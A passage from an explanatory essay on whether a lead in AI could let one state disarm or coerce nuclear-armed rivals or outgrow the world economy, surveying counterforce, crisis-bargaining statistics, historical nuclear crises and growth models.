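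*A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) criticises the cost-exchange test, partly because it assumes that the adversary knows the true ratio. The test also ignores how rich each side is. A country with ten times its rival's budget could accept quite a bad ratio and still win the arms race, so an AI leader whose economy had grown far larger than its rival's might not need cheap interceptors.

The rival would not have to rely on missiles either. Cimbala and Lowther's *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise* describes several weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, designed to get around American missile defences. One was a long-range nuclear torpedo, now called Poseidon. Fearon adds that a desperate state could hide small nuclear devices in an enemy's country in advance, much as smugglers bring in drugs. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bomber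 bases. A country with a lead in AI would have to be confident of stopping all these kinds of attack too.

### How fast the attacker could move

Most of the countermeasures above take time, so the defender's ability to retaliate depends heavily on whether it can adapt as fast as the attacker's advantage grows. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that a very fast intelligence explosion could create dangerous periods of vulnerability. Slow bureaucracies could also create them during fairly ordinary technological progress, as happened when the Soviet navy was late to make its submarines quieter.

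Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build the necessary satellites, interceptors and missiles after getting a large enough lead in AI. That is much longer than the few months that separate the best American and Chinese models. The rival would notice the launch of 100,000 interceptors and could use those years to build decoys, launchers and torpedoes. Pimpale replies that the side with better AI would find ways to defeat each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent new ones. But it would still have to build what it designed, and some countermeasures, such as nets over roads, take less time to build than satellites.

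A breakthrough in analysis would be harder to notice. As Winter-Levy points out, if the United States already had the necessary radar images and sonar recordings, and a new AI made sense of them, nothing visible would change. This route seems the most worrying if the leading country has only a short lead, because it would not need years of construction to find the weapons, though it would still need them for missile defence.

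*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Pimpale's and Fearon's. It argues that nuclear weapons give states time, but that this time helps only those with advanced AI of their own. China could use it to improve its forces, so according to the essay the United States probably could not disarm it. Russia has a large and varied arsenal, but hardly any AI industry, so its arsenal might slowly become obsolete. Small nuclear powers are the most exposed, because they have few warheads and depend more on others.

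This ranking seems about right, except that Russia could probably keep its forces safe for a long time with fairly simple technology, and could also get AI from China. Fearon's confidence looks harder to justify for North Korea, whose arsenal is small and whose submarines are primitive. An attacker might need to find only a few dozen launchers, and defences that would be useless against Russia might stop the one or two missiles that survived.

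### How sure a leader would have to be

Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this strongly enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

Experts disagree about how much of a rival's arsenal a first strike would have to destroy to be useful. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent is of little use. China has about 600 warheads, and the remaining 60 could destroy many American cities. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If they are right, AI could matter long before it made a perfect strike possible, because being able to destroy even part of an arsenal might make American threats more believable.

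A leader's willingness to strike first also depends on the circumstances. In peacetime, the alternative is to leave things as they are, so a strike without near-certain success looks insane. In a war that seems about to turn nuclear, the alternative is to be hit first, and a strike that would probably destroy most of the enemy's weapons might look like the lesser evil. Fearon therefore considers a planned attack in peacetime unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

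On present evidence, AI seems likely to weaken some parts of some arsenals. Disarming Russia or China would require a lead in AI that lasted for years, a rival that failed to respond, and a leader willing to bet on an untested plan. An intelligence explosion might provide the lead, but it would not make the other two conditions much more likely.

### When states merely fear that they are vulnerable

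A government can start protecting its weapons without proof that they are vulnerable. Fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm it could even motivate it to attack the rival's AI projects.

The most obvious response is to build more weapons. *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (Kroenig and Rosenstein, 2026) says the United States will soon have to deter two adversaries with arsenals as large as its own, because China is expanding its arsenal so quickly. That expansion began before anyone had serious reason to fear AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe Pimpale's forecast, they would have a reason to build even more, and the United States would probably respond.

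Launch on warning is quicker and cheaper to adopt than new weapons, but more dangerous. A country that adopts it fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos but leaves only minutes to discover a mistake. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors. AI might make such errors rarer, but a rival with better AI might learn how to cause them.

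Leaders who fear assassination or a cyberattack could let more officers order a launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, warn that such leaders might also build "dead hand" systems that retaliate automatically, and that either step would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. Smaller precautions, such as driving missile trucks faster or sending submarines fewer messages, also carry risks.

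These measures make a conventional war more dangerous. An AI-assisted cyberattack meant only to blind an enemy's air defences might also reach the enemy's nuclear control systems. The enemy could easily mistake this for the start of a disarming strike. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* notes that several nuclear states seem to have adopted plans that demand more of their command networks, so less damage to those networks would push them to escalate.

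Uncertainty can also restrain both sides. The Modern War Institute points out that an attacker who cannot tell submarines from decoys has less reason to strike first. But the defender is also unsure whether its decoys work. Press remarks that even people who doubt that AI will find hidden weapons accept that the officers responsible for those weapons will feel less safe.

A treaty could limit satellites or interceptors, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign one when only its rival would benefit. Each country can still do a good deal by itself to protect its forces. Press argues that a mixture of silos, mobile missiles and other forces can survive without launch on warning or a huge expansion. A government with that mixture would not have to treat every ambiguous radar signal as the start of an attack.

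## Whether nuclear superiority lets a state coerce a nuclear-armed rival

The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and American conventional forces are far better. But, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russian leaders care enough about, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war. A country that led in AI but could not disarm its nuclear-armed rivals would start with similarly limited leverage over them.

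To dominate other countries, a state would need compellence, which means using threats to make a country change what it is doing or give something up. Telling a rival to close its largest data centres would be compellence. Theorists have long considered this harder than deterrence, which only requires the target to refrain from something, such as invading a neighbour. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) accuse supporters of nuclear superiority of confusing compellence with deterrence, and of assuming that weapons that prevent attacks must also be good at extracting concessions.

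### Bargaining with the risk of war

In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a state can benefit from a threat that it would be mad to carry out. No sane president would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant city, but a president can, for example, send warships to stop a convoy, which makes an unplanned war a little more likely, and leave the other side to decide whether to go on. Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking, in which the danger grows for both sides until one of them can't stand it and gives way.

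In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match and nuclear conflict to an auction. A strong wrestler can throw a weaker one even if the weaker one wants to win more. In an auction, the prize goes to whoever is willing to bid the most. Nuclear states bid by accepting risk or limited nuclear damage, so a country whose army has just lost a battle can still bid. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but here both sides have to live through the danger.

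A simple rule shows how far a state should go. Suppose it would lose something worth *V* by giving way, and a war would cost it *C*. If it stands firm, there is a probability *p* of war, and otherwise the other side backs down. Its expected loss from standing firm is *pC*, so it should stand firm as long as

p < V/C.

Strategists call V/C the state's critical risk. Daniel Ellsberg set out a version of the rule in a 1959 lecture on blackmail.

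A disputed island might be worth 5 to the challenger and 20 to the defender, whose people live there. If each side would lose 100 in a war, the challenger will tolerate a 5 percent risk of war and the defender 20 percent, so the challenger should give way first. If better missile defences halve the challenger's expected losses to 50, it will tolerate a 10 percent risk, which is still less than the defender will. If they cut its losses to 10, it will tolerate 50 percent, and the defender should give way first. The two sides tolerate equal risk when the challenger expects to lose 25, so its superiority changes who should give way only if it eliminates more than three quarters of the damage the challenger would otherwise expect.

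The coercing state could also try to make war worse for the defender. Quadrupling the defender's losses would reduce its critical risk to 5 percent. But in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, the political scientist Charles Glaser doubted that this works between states that can already destroy each other. A government that expects to lose all its cities has little more to fear from a larger arsenal.

The rule depends on each side knowing its own numbers, and it does not cover cases where they misjudge each other's. A defender has a strong incentive to pretend that the island is worth 80. If the challenger has heard such claims before and ignores this one, both may continue past the point where one of them should have stopped.

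### Why the statistics disagree

Political scientists have tried to answer this question with statistics on past crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that a bigger arsenal reduces the harm its owner can expect from a nuclear war (it lowers *C*), so the owner can run greater risks even if the other side can retaliate. He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which gave 52 observations because some crises involved several countries, and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win.

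The same issue of the journal carried almost the opposite result. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 compellent threats and concluded that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compelling other states. They expanded the study into a book in 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear states succeeded with 20 percent of their threats and other states with 32 percent. When nuclear states threatened countries without nuclear weapons, they succeeded 16 percent of the time.

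The disagreement arises partly because a state can win a crisis without compelling its rival to do anything. In 1995 and 1996 China held military exercises to intimidate Taiwan, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier. Kroenig counts this as an American victory. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that at most the American arsenal deterred China, which gave nothing up. They also count crises instead of pairs of countries, and find that the side with nuclear superiority won only 10 of the 20 crises.

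Their own figures have problems too. Kroenig (2013) objected in the same online debate that some of their models implied that militarily weaker states made more successful threats, which he found absurd. The result could make sense if weak states keep quiet unless they are fairly sure of success, while strong states demand more. If a strong state asks for 90 percent of a disputed province and a weak state asks for 30 percent, each might succeed half the time, but the strong state would gain three times as much, an advantage that success rates alone would not show.

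Most of the cases also had little to do with nuclear weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser 2024) found that only 6 of the 50 threats made by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and 17 percent of Kroenig's cases, involved a nuclear threat aimed at changing the status quo. The data include crises in which nobody threatened to use nuclear weapons, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and a reported delivery of Soviet fighter jets to Nicaragua in 1984.

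A third group of studies examines whether warhead counts measure superiority at all. Having 1.1 times as many weapons as an opponent probably means nothing, but Kroenig's test counts it as superiority. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) reports that Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin tried every possible threshold. They found that the side with more warheads had an advantage when one extra warhead counted as superiority, but the advantage disappeared when they looked only at crises in which one side had at least twice as many. When one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred the stronger one 82 percent of the time.

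*Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, also found Kroenig's result fragile and linked winning to having forces that could survive a first strike. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports that superiority was no longer a significant factor when David Logan re-estimated Kroenig's models with better measures.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
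| --- | --- | --- |
| Kroenig | 52 pairings of states in 20 nuclear crises | The side with more warheads was more likely to win |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 compellent threats, 50 of them by nuclear states | Nuclear states succeeded less often than others |
| Carnegie Endowment | Nuclear crises, sorted by how unequal the arsenals were | No advantage once one side had twice as many weapons |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats aimed at changing the status quo | Three succeeded |

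Fanlo and Sukin's result seems the most damaging to Kroenig, because if superiority helped states win crises, a large lead should help more than a small one. But few crises have involved very unequal arsenals, and in many of those the weaker side had more at stake. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue that findings differ between studies because crises work in different ways, so a study's result depends on which ones it includes. The individual cases are probably more informative than these averages.

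### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it used them once to compel a surrender. After destroying Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, it threatened Japan with more atomic attacks, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. Downes and Glaser count this as a success, but stress that Japan had not known about the bomb and so had never taken it into account. Japan had also nearly lost the war already, and the Soviet Union attacked it on 9 August.

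The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. The US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with at a conference in London that September. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made jokes about it, and the conference ended without agreement. Stalin kept control of Poland and Romania, rejected American plans for controlling atomic energy, and backed the Communists who took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

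In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, so the bomb may have helped to deter a war. But it did not get the roads reopened quickly, and the blockade lasted until May 1949.

Part of the explanation is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounded. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and crews needed many hours to assemble each one. Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but were too few to decide a war. The United States also had a great deal to lose in a war, even though no Soviet bomb could hit New York, because the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

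The two sides also valued Eastern Europe very differently. Stalin wanted a belt of obedient states after a war that had killed about 27 million Soviet people. Americans disliked what was happening in Warsaw, but few of them wanted to fight over it, and the government rejected hawks' proposals for a preventive war. The monopoly is therefore better evidence of what a reluctant leader with few weapons could do than of what a ruthless one with many could have done. A country that led in AI might be in a similar position if it had developed a powerful new weapon but deployed only a few dozen copies.

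### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest evidence that nuclear superiority helps a state coerce a nuclear-armed rival. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. President Kennedy demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles they were secretly installing in Cuba, ordered a naval blockade, and put strategic forces on their second-highest level of alert. Within two weeks of Kennedy learning about the missiles, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them.

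But in return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser conclude that both sides got part of what they wanted. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean, so it could have attacked the missile sites without using nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how much of Khrushchev's retreat was due to America's larger nuclear arsenal.

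Kennedy does not seem to have thought American nuclear superiority mattered much in the Cuban missile crisis. On the first day, he told his advisers that the Soviets already had enough weapons to blow up the United States. Preble and Ruiz rely heavily on evidence of this kind, and argue that leaders in nuclear crises have found superiority irrelevant at best. That describes Kennedy's thinking fairly, but whether a threat works depends on what its target believes. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) argues that Bell and Macdonald were wrong to conclude that the United States had no military reason to strike first. If so, Khrushchev had grounds to fear the American arsenal, whatever Kennedy thought of it.

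Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. Taken literally, the critical-risk rule would then imply that getting the missiles out mattered at least a third as much as avoiding a nuclear war. Kennedy surely didn't believe that. He reduced the risk by making concessions, an option the simple rule leaves out.

Some of the danger was also outside his control. On 27 October, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to fire it, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

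### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China had perhaps fifty and few ways to deliver them.

The Soviets wanted China to return to talks about the border. In June their bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but this had no effect. In August Soviet diplomats began asking foreign governments how they would react to a real attack. This time Chinese leaders took the threat seriously. They agreed to talks, and by October many of them had left Beijing for fear of a surprise strike.

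Downes and Glaser classify the August threat as a success. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that it worked but reasonably call the Soviet victory "feeble". China gave up very little by talking to the Soviets, and the talks did not settle the border. A 1991 treaty eventually left Zhenbao to China. The standard dataset codes the crisis as a stalemate, but Kroenig recoded it as a Soviet victory, which makes it a win for the side with nuclear superiority. With only 20 crises, a coding choice like this can change a result.

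This seems to be the closest historical parallel to an AI leader threatening a much weaker nuclear state. The stronger state had an enormous advantage and looked seriously prepared to attack, which led to a meeting.

### The United States and North Korea

The United States has demanded for more than thirty years that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons programme. North Korea has built dozens of bombs since its first test in 2006, along with missiles that can probably reach American cities. Fearon sees no sign that America's thousands of extra warheads have helped it change Kim Jong Un's behaviour.

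The critical-risk rule explains this. If Kim gave way on anything that threatens the regime, he could well lose his power and his life, which would be nearly as bad for him as a war. His critical risk on such issues is therefore close to 100 percent. The United States would like him to disarm, but not enough to accept the loss of Los Angeles.

North Korea's nuclear weapons can't fully explain why the United States failed to stop its nuclear programme, because the United States was also failing before the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but it was cautious partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. North Korea could already hurt its enemies without defeating their armies, and nuclear weapons greatly increased that ability.

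Nuclear weapons have not let North Korea coerce others very effectively either. It has threatened the United States many times, but the main international sanctions are still in place. A small arsenal seems to protect a government from its enemies without giving it much power to coerce them.

### Whether AI superiority would be different

Most advantages an AI leader might gain would not change the result of the auction, because only a disarming strike or very good missile defences would reduce how many of its cities a rival could destroy. No state in these cases was confident that it could completely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, so we can't infer from them how a state with that confidence would behave. If AI did produce that confidence, the critical-risk rule gives some reason to expect the leader to win most confrontations.

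Anything short of that works less well as the leader demands more, because the defender then has more at stake. In the island example, the defender cared four times as much as the challenger. If the challenger demanded that the defender give up advanced AI for good, the defender might see this as the end of its independence and value the stake at 80. Its critical risk would be 80 percent. A challenger whose own stake was still 5 would have to eliminate about 94 percent of its expected losses before it would accept more risk than the defender. The challenger's stake might also rise if it feared that the rival's AI would otherwise come to dominate it. Both sides would then tolerate very high risks, and the crisis could easily end in war.

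The leading state would do better to pursue small gains. It could disable one satellite or seize one disputed reef, and leave the rival to decide whether that was worth a nuclear threat. Schelling called these "salami tactics" because they take one thin slice at a time. Superior conventional and cyber forces make each gain easier to take, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state win marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent. This looks like the most realistic way for AI superiority to produce gains against a nuclear rival, but a government that has suffered several such losses will start to treat the next one as a matter of survival.

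AI could also change bargaining by letting a state make threats that its rival did not foresee. Downes and Glaser argue that a state that sees a nuclear threat coming stays in the dispute only if it is determined enough to face one, so foreseeable threats tend to meet stubborn opponents. An unexpected threat can reach a government that would have stayed out of the dispute if it had known. Of the four threats they classify at least partly as surprises, two succeeded, compared with one of the other six. The sample is tiny, but the same logic would apply to an AI capability that the leading state had kept secret. That state would still have to prove that the capability was real. The Soviet Union surprised Britain and France with a nuclear threat over Suez in 1956, but it was bluffing. Britain and France did withdraw, though probably because of American financial pressure rather than the threat.

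### States without nuclear weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The rest could not answer an AI leader's threats by raising the risk of nuclear war, so their contest with it would be much more like Fearon's wrestling match.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's low success rates are less reassuring than they may seem. Their list of failed American threats includes Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990 and 2003, Serbia in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001. In each case the United States then went to war and got much of what it had demanded, at least for a while. It removed Panama's ruler within weeks and drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The threats failed because the targets thought they could survive a war, or thought the United States would not fight one. If AI made such wars quicker and less deadly for the attacker, both beliefs would become harder to hold, and threats might start to work without a war.

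Occupying a country would remain difficult. The Taliban returned to power in 2021 after twenty years of war against far better-armed opponents. But the leading country would not need to occupy a small state if it only wanted that state to hand over a port or shut down a data centre.

Some non-nuclear states have a nuclear-armed protector. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, but Preble and Ruiz recall the old doubt about whether it would risk Boston to save Berlin. A protector falling behind in AI might be even less willing to take such a risk. If the United States led in AI and began making demands of its allies, its nuclear guarantee would not help them.

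## Whether one country's economy could outgrow the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China, if it led in AI, could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He thinks this would require a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

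### Growth that feeds on itself

Under ordinary exponential growth, a big economy does not outgrow a small one. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow by 2 percent a year, it will still be about eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change this because an economy could then produce its own workers. Today a country can use its output to build more factories, but not more people to work in them. With AI and capable robots, it could double its workforce along with its machines, and so double its output. That alone would produce faster exponential growth. But a larger AI workforce would also invent more, so each doubling might take less time than the one before, which economists call superexponential growth.

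Davidson illustrates it with a simple equation. If *Y* is a country's output and *k* is a constant, then

dY/dt = kY².

The growth rate is kY, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If output starts at Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and two countries start at sizes 2 and 1, with no trade or copying between them:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
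| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The smaller country starts five years behind and stays five years behind. Its share of total output collapses because five years of growth eventually adds far more output than it did at the start, just as a fixed lag between AI models matters more when progress speeds up.

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 5, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson's argument works with much less growth. If one country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's and both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years and the lag is still 14 years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. It then produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

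The equation treats size as the only difference between countries, but in 1800 China's economy was much larger than Britain's, and Britain's grew faster. A lead in AI would mean a higher *k*. If the smaller country in the example had a *k* of 0.3, it would catch up with the larger one after two and a half years and then pull ahead. So better technology can make up for a smaller economy, provided the larger country does not get the same technology first.

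### Why the leader would need half the world's output

Countries also trade, and two economies that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had the same AI and the others traded with each other but not with the United States, they would together form the larger economy. With starting sizes of 3 and 1 and the same *k* of 0.1, the American share would fall from 25 percent to under 5 percent in three years. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

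He thinks the American economy could outgrow the rest of the world's. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during its industrial rise. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. An eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States roughly 70 percent of world output.

This projection depends heavily on the choice of dates. The eightfold rise, from 1 to 8 percent, happened between 1500 and 1900, and much of it came before the steam engine. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain had 2.9 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. If the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's grew by the same factor, the United States would have about 52 percent. Starting in 1820, when Britain already had 5.2 percent, would give it about 38 percent. Britain's share of the world's population also grew a good deal between 1500 and 1900,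 though AI workers might play the same role for the United States. The British case shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share, but it is weak support for a figure as precise as 70 percent.

A bloc would start much closer to half of world output. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia and gets 50.5 percent. Australia produces 1.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half without it. These shares use market exchange rates, which are suitable for comparing what countries can buy abroad. Economists adjust for local prices to compare the volume of goods and services. On that basis, the Council of Economic Advisers puts the EU's share at 14 percent. The American share is about 15 percent, and the whole bloc's is less than 40 percent.

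People might also refuse to join a bloc because they foresee that some of its members could later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, and that some people would take the risk. Within a single country, the government could prevent a split.

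The reply works well for a single country but less well for the American bloc. The United States would produce almost exactly half of the bloc's output, so it would be well placed to outgrow its allies afterwards. European governments would have to spend decades trusting whichever leaders Americans elected.

### What no country makes alone

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for essential parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan produces about 90 percent of some chemicals that chipmakers need, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. It concludes that neither the United States nor China can win economically by itself.

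Davidson accepts that suddenly ending trade would greatly reduce the leader's output, but thinks the leader might do it anyway. In his example, ending trade cuts every country's output to a third, so a leader with more than half of the world's output still has more than half afterwards. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its original level in 19 months. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to demand better terms.

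The example works only if both sides suffer about equally. If the leader began with 60 percent of world output and lost two thirds of its own, while the others lost only one third of theirs, its share would fall to 43 percent, making it the smaller economy. Nobody knows how long even a superintelligence would need to reproduce ASML's machines, so a cautious government would probably replace its foreign suppliers before cutting ties with them. That would give the other countries years to prepare.

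### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson thinks the most serious objection is that other countries could copy the leader. Followers can buy and take apart products that the leader had to invent. Japan and South Korea grew much faster than the United States for decades after the Second World War because they could adopt machines and methods that already existed, and both ended up with incomes not far below the American level. China has followed a similar path since the 1980s.

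AGI might spread production technology even further, because AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. In one of Davidson's examples, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the business, they would have to charge less, and German firms might keep most of the profit. The German government could tax the output in any case.

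Washington could forbid such sales, as it already restricts exports of AI chips. But companies would keep pressing for permission, because each sale makes an American company richer while the damage to America's relative position is spread across the country. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would sustain the effort, partly because deliberately making other democracies poorer would offend many Americans. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would exclude authoritarian states, or that a small group would seize power in the leading country and then control its trade.

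The faster the leader grows, the faster followers would have to copy its technology to keep the gap from widening. Suppose the followers use factory technology that is ten years old. When the world economy grows 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, that lag makes the leader about 1.3 times as productive as its followers. If the leader's economy doubled every two years, the same lag would make it 32 times as productive. Followers could keep the ratio near its present level only by cutting their lag to less than a year.

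A country whose AI was a few months behind the leader's would have artificial engineers to copy the leader's new machines, and they would start with a working example. It would fall hopelessly behind only if those few months made a huge difference to the quality of the AI. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think copying would be impossible, because human engineers would take as long as ever to work out how a new machine was made, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. This seems right for countries that have only human engineers.

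The leader also needs time to build. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, at about $400 trillion. If the American share is a quarter, as it is for output, the United States has $100 trillion and everyone else has $300 trillion. Davidson guesses that physical capital could double about once a year soon after AGI. The United States would then need 19 months to overtake the rest of the world, even if the others built nothing. That is much longer than the present gap between American and Chinese models. If factories and robots could double every month, the United States would need about seven weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

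### When a lead fades and when it compounds

Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study that builds partly on Davidson's work, models a leading bloc and a following one. Output per person depends on the capital each person has, the quality of the technology, and how widely the economy uses AI. If a 30 percent share of income goes to capital, the leader's advantage in output per person is

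(capital ratio)^0.3 × (quality ratio × AI use ratio)^0.7.

Investment can amplify a technological lead. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and its wider use of AI doubles its effective workforce. With equal capital, the leader produces 4^0.7, or about 2.6, times as much per person. If investors then build up the leader's capital in proportion to its higher output, it produces 4 times as much. How quickly capital moves therefore affects how long the follower has to react.

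Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions about copying, learning, investment and hardware. In some, copying gradually eliminated the lead. In others, a modest lead grew into a gap of a hundredfold or more in income per person, roughly the present gap between the United States and Niger. An intelligence explosion could produce such a gap. The leader could also produce one by learning from wide use of AI, improving its models, and spending the profits on more hardware until the follower could no longer afford to compete.

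In the simulations, a follower could delay or prevent the slower, investment-driven kind of dominance, especially if it acted early, but it could do much less about an established intelligence explosion. These results show that both outcomes are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how likely either is, because the ranges for many inputs are guesses. The main version also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that people can control it.

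### What economists expect

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve of them put the extra growth from AI at less than 3 percentage points a year. The other two come from models in which machines take over most or all human work. Korinek and Suh's model produces growth of about 18 percent a year, and Epoch AI's produces about 30 percent.

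A rough calculation shows what such numbers would do to America's position. Suppose the United States has a quarter of world output, every country would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, and only the United States benefits from AI:

| Forecast | Effect on growth | American share after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT | 0.07 points extra a year | 25% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points extra a year | 28% |
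| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year in total | 56% |
| Epoch AI | 30% a year in total | 77% |

The first two rows fall far short of half, even though the calculation assumes no benefit for the rest of the world. The last two rows count time only from when growth reaches those rates, which could be many years away. Epoch AI's figure is for the whole world, and the lead researcher on its model expects slower progress than the model predicts.

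Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. He takes 20 percent of American work tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those in that time, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would save about 27 percent of the labour cost of each automated task, and labour is only part of the total cost. These inputs come from studies of what AI could do in 2023 and 2024. AI has become far more capable since then, so the estimate now looks too low, though his point that companies automate only where it is profitable still holds.

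Bottlenecks are a more lasting reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose AI cannot do 20 percent of all work, and nothing useful can be made without that work. Even if machines did the other 80 percent instantly and everyone moved into the remaining jobs, output could rise only fivefold. After that, growth would depend on how fast people could do the remaining work. A power station still needs a permit, a site and several years of construction, and a new drug still needs trials in patients.

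Bottlenecks rule out the runaway growth in Davidson's equation, but one country could still greatly increase its share of world output. If American output rose fivefold while everyone else's stayed the same, the American share would rise from 25 to 62 percent. That gain would last only until other countries adopted the same technology, so how quickly they can copy it matters at least as much as the maximum rate of growth.

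In a January 2026 paper on whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, the Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates that AI will add from about 1 percent to 45 percent to GDP, mostly over ten years. It also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines that can do every human task raise growth to 45 percent a year. But the Council largely leaves AGI out of its analysis, so the paper provides little evidence for or against Davidson.

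They do point out that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and say this appears to rule out the lowest estimates. That inference is weak because the lowest estimates are mainly about productivity, and building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI inside it never makes anyone more productive.

### Who has gained so far

Investment in AI is much more geographically concentrated than the use of AI. Private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024 and about $50 billion into AI in the whole EU, according to the White House economists. Yet Americans account for only 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, though low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent.

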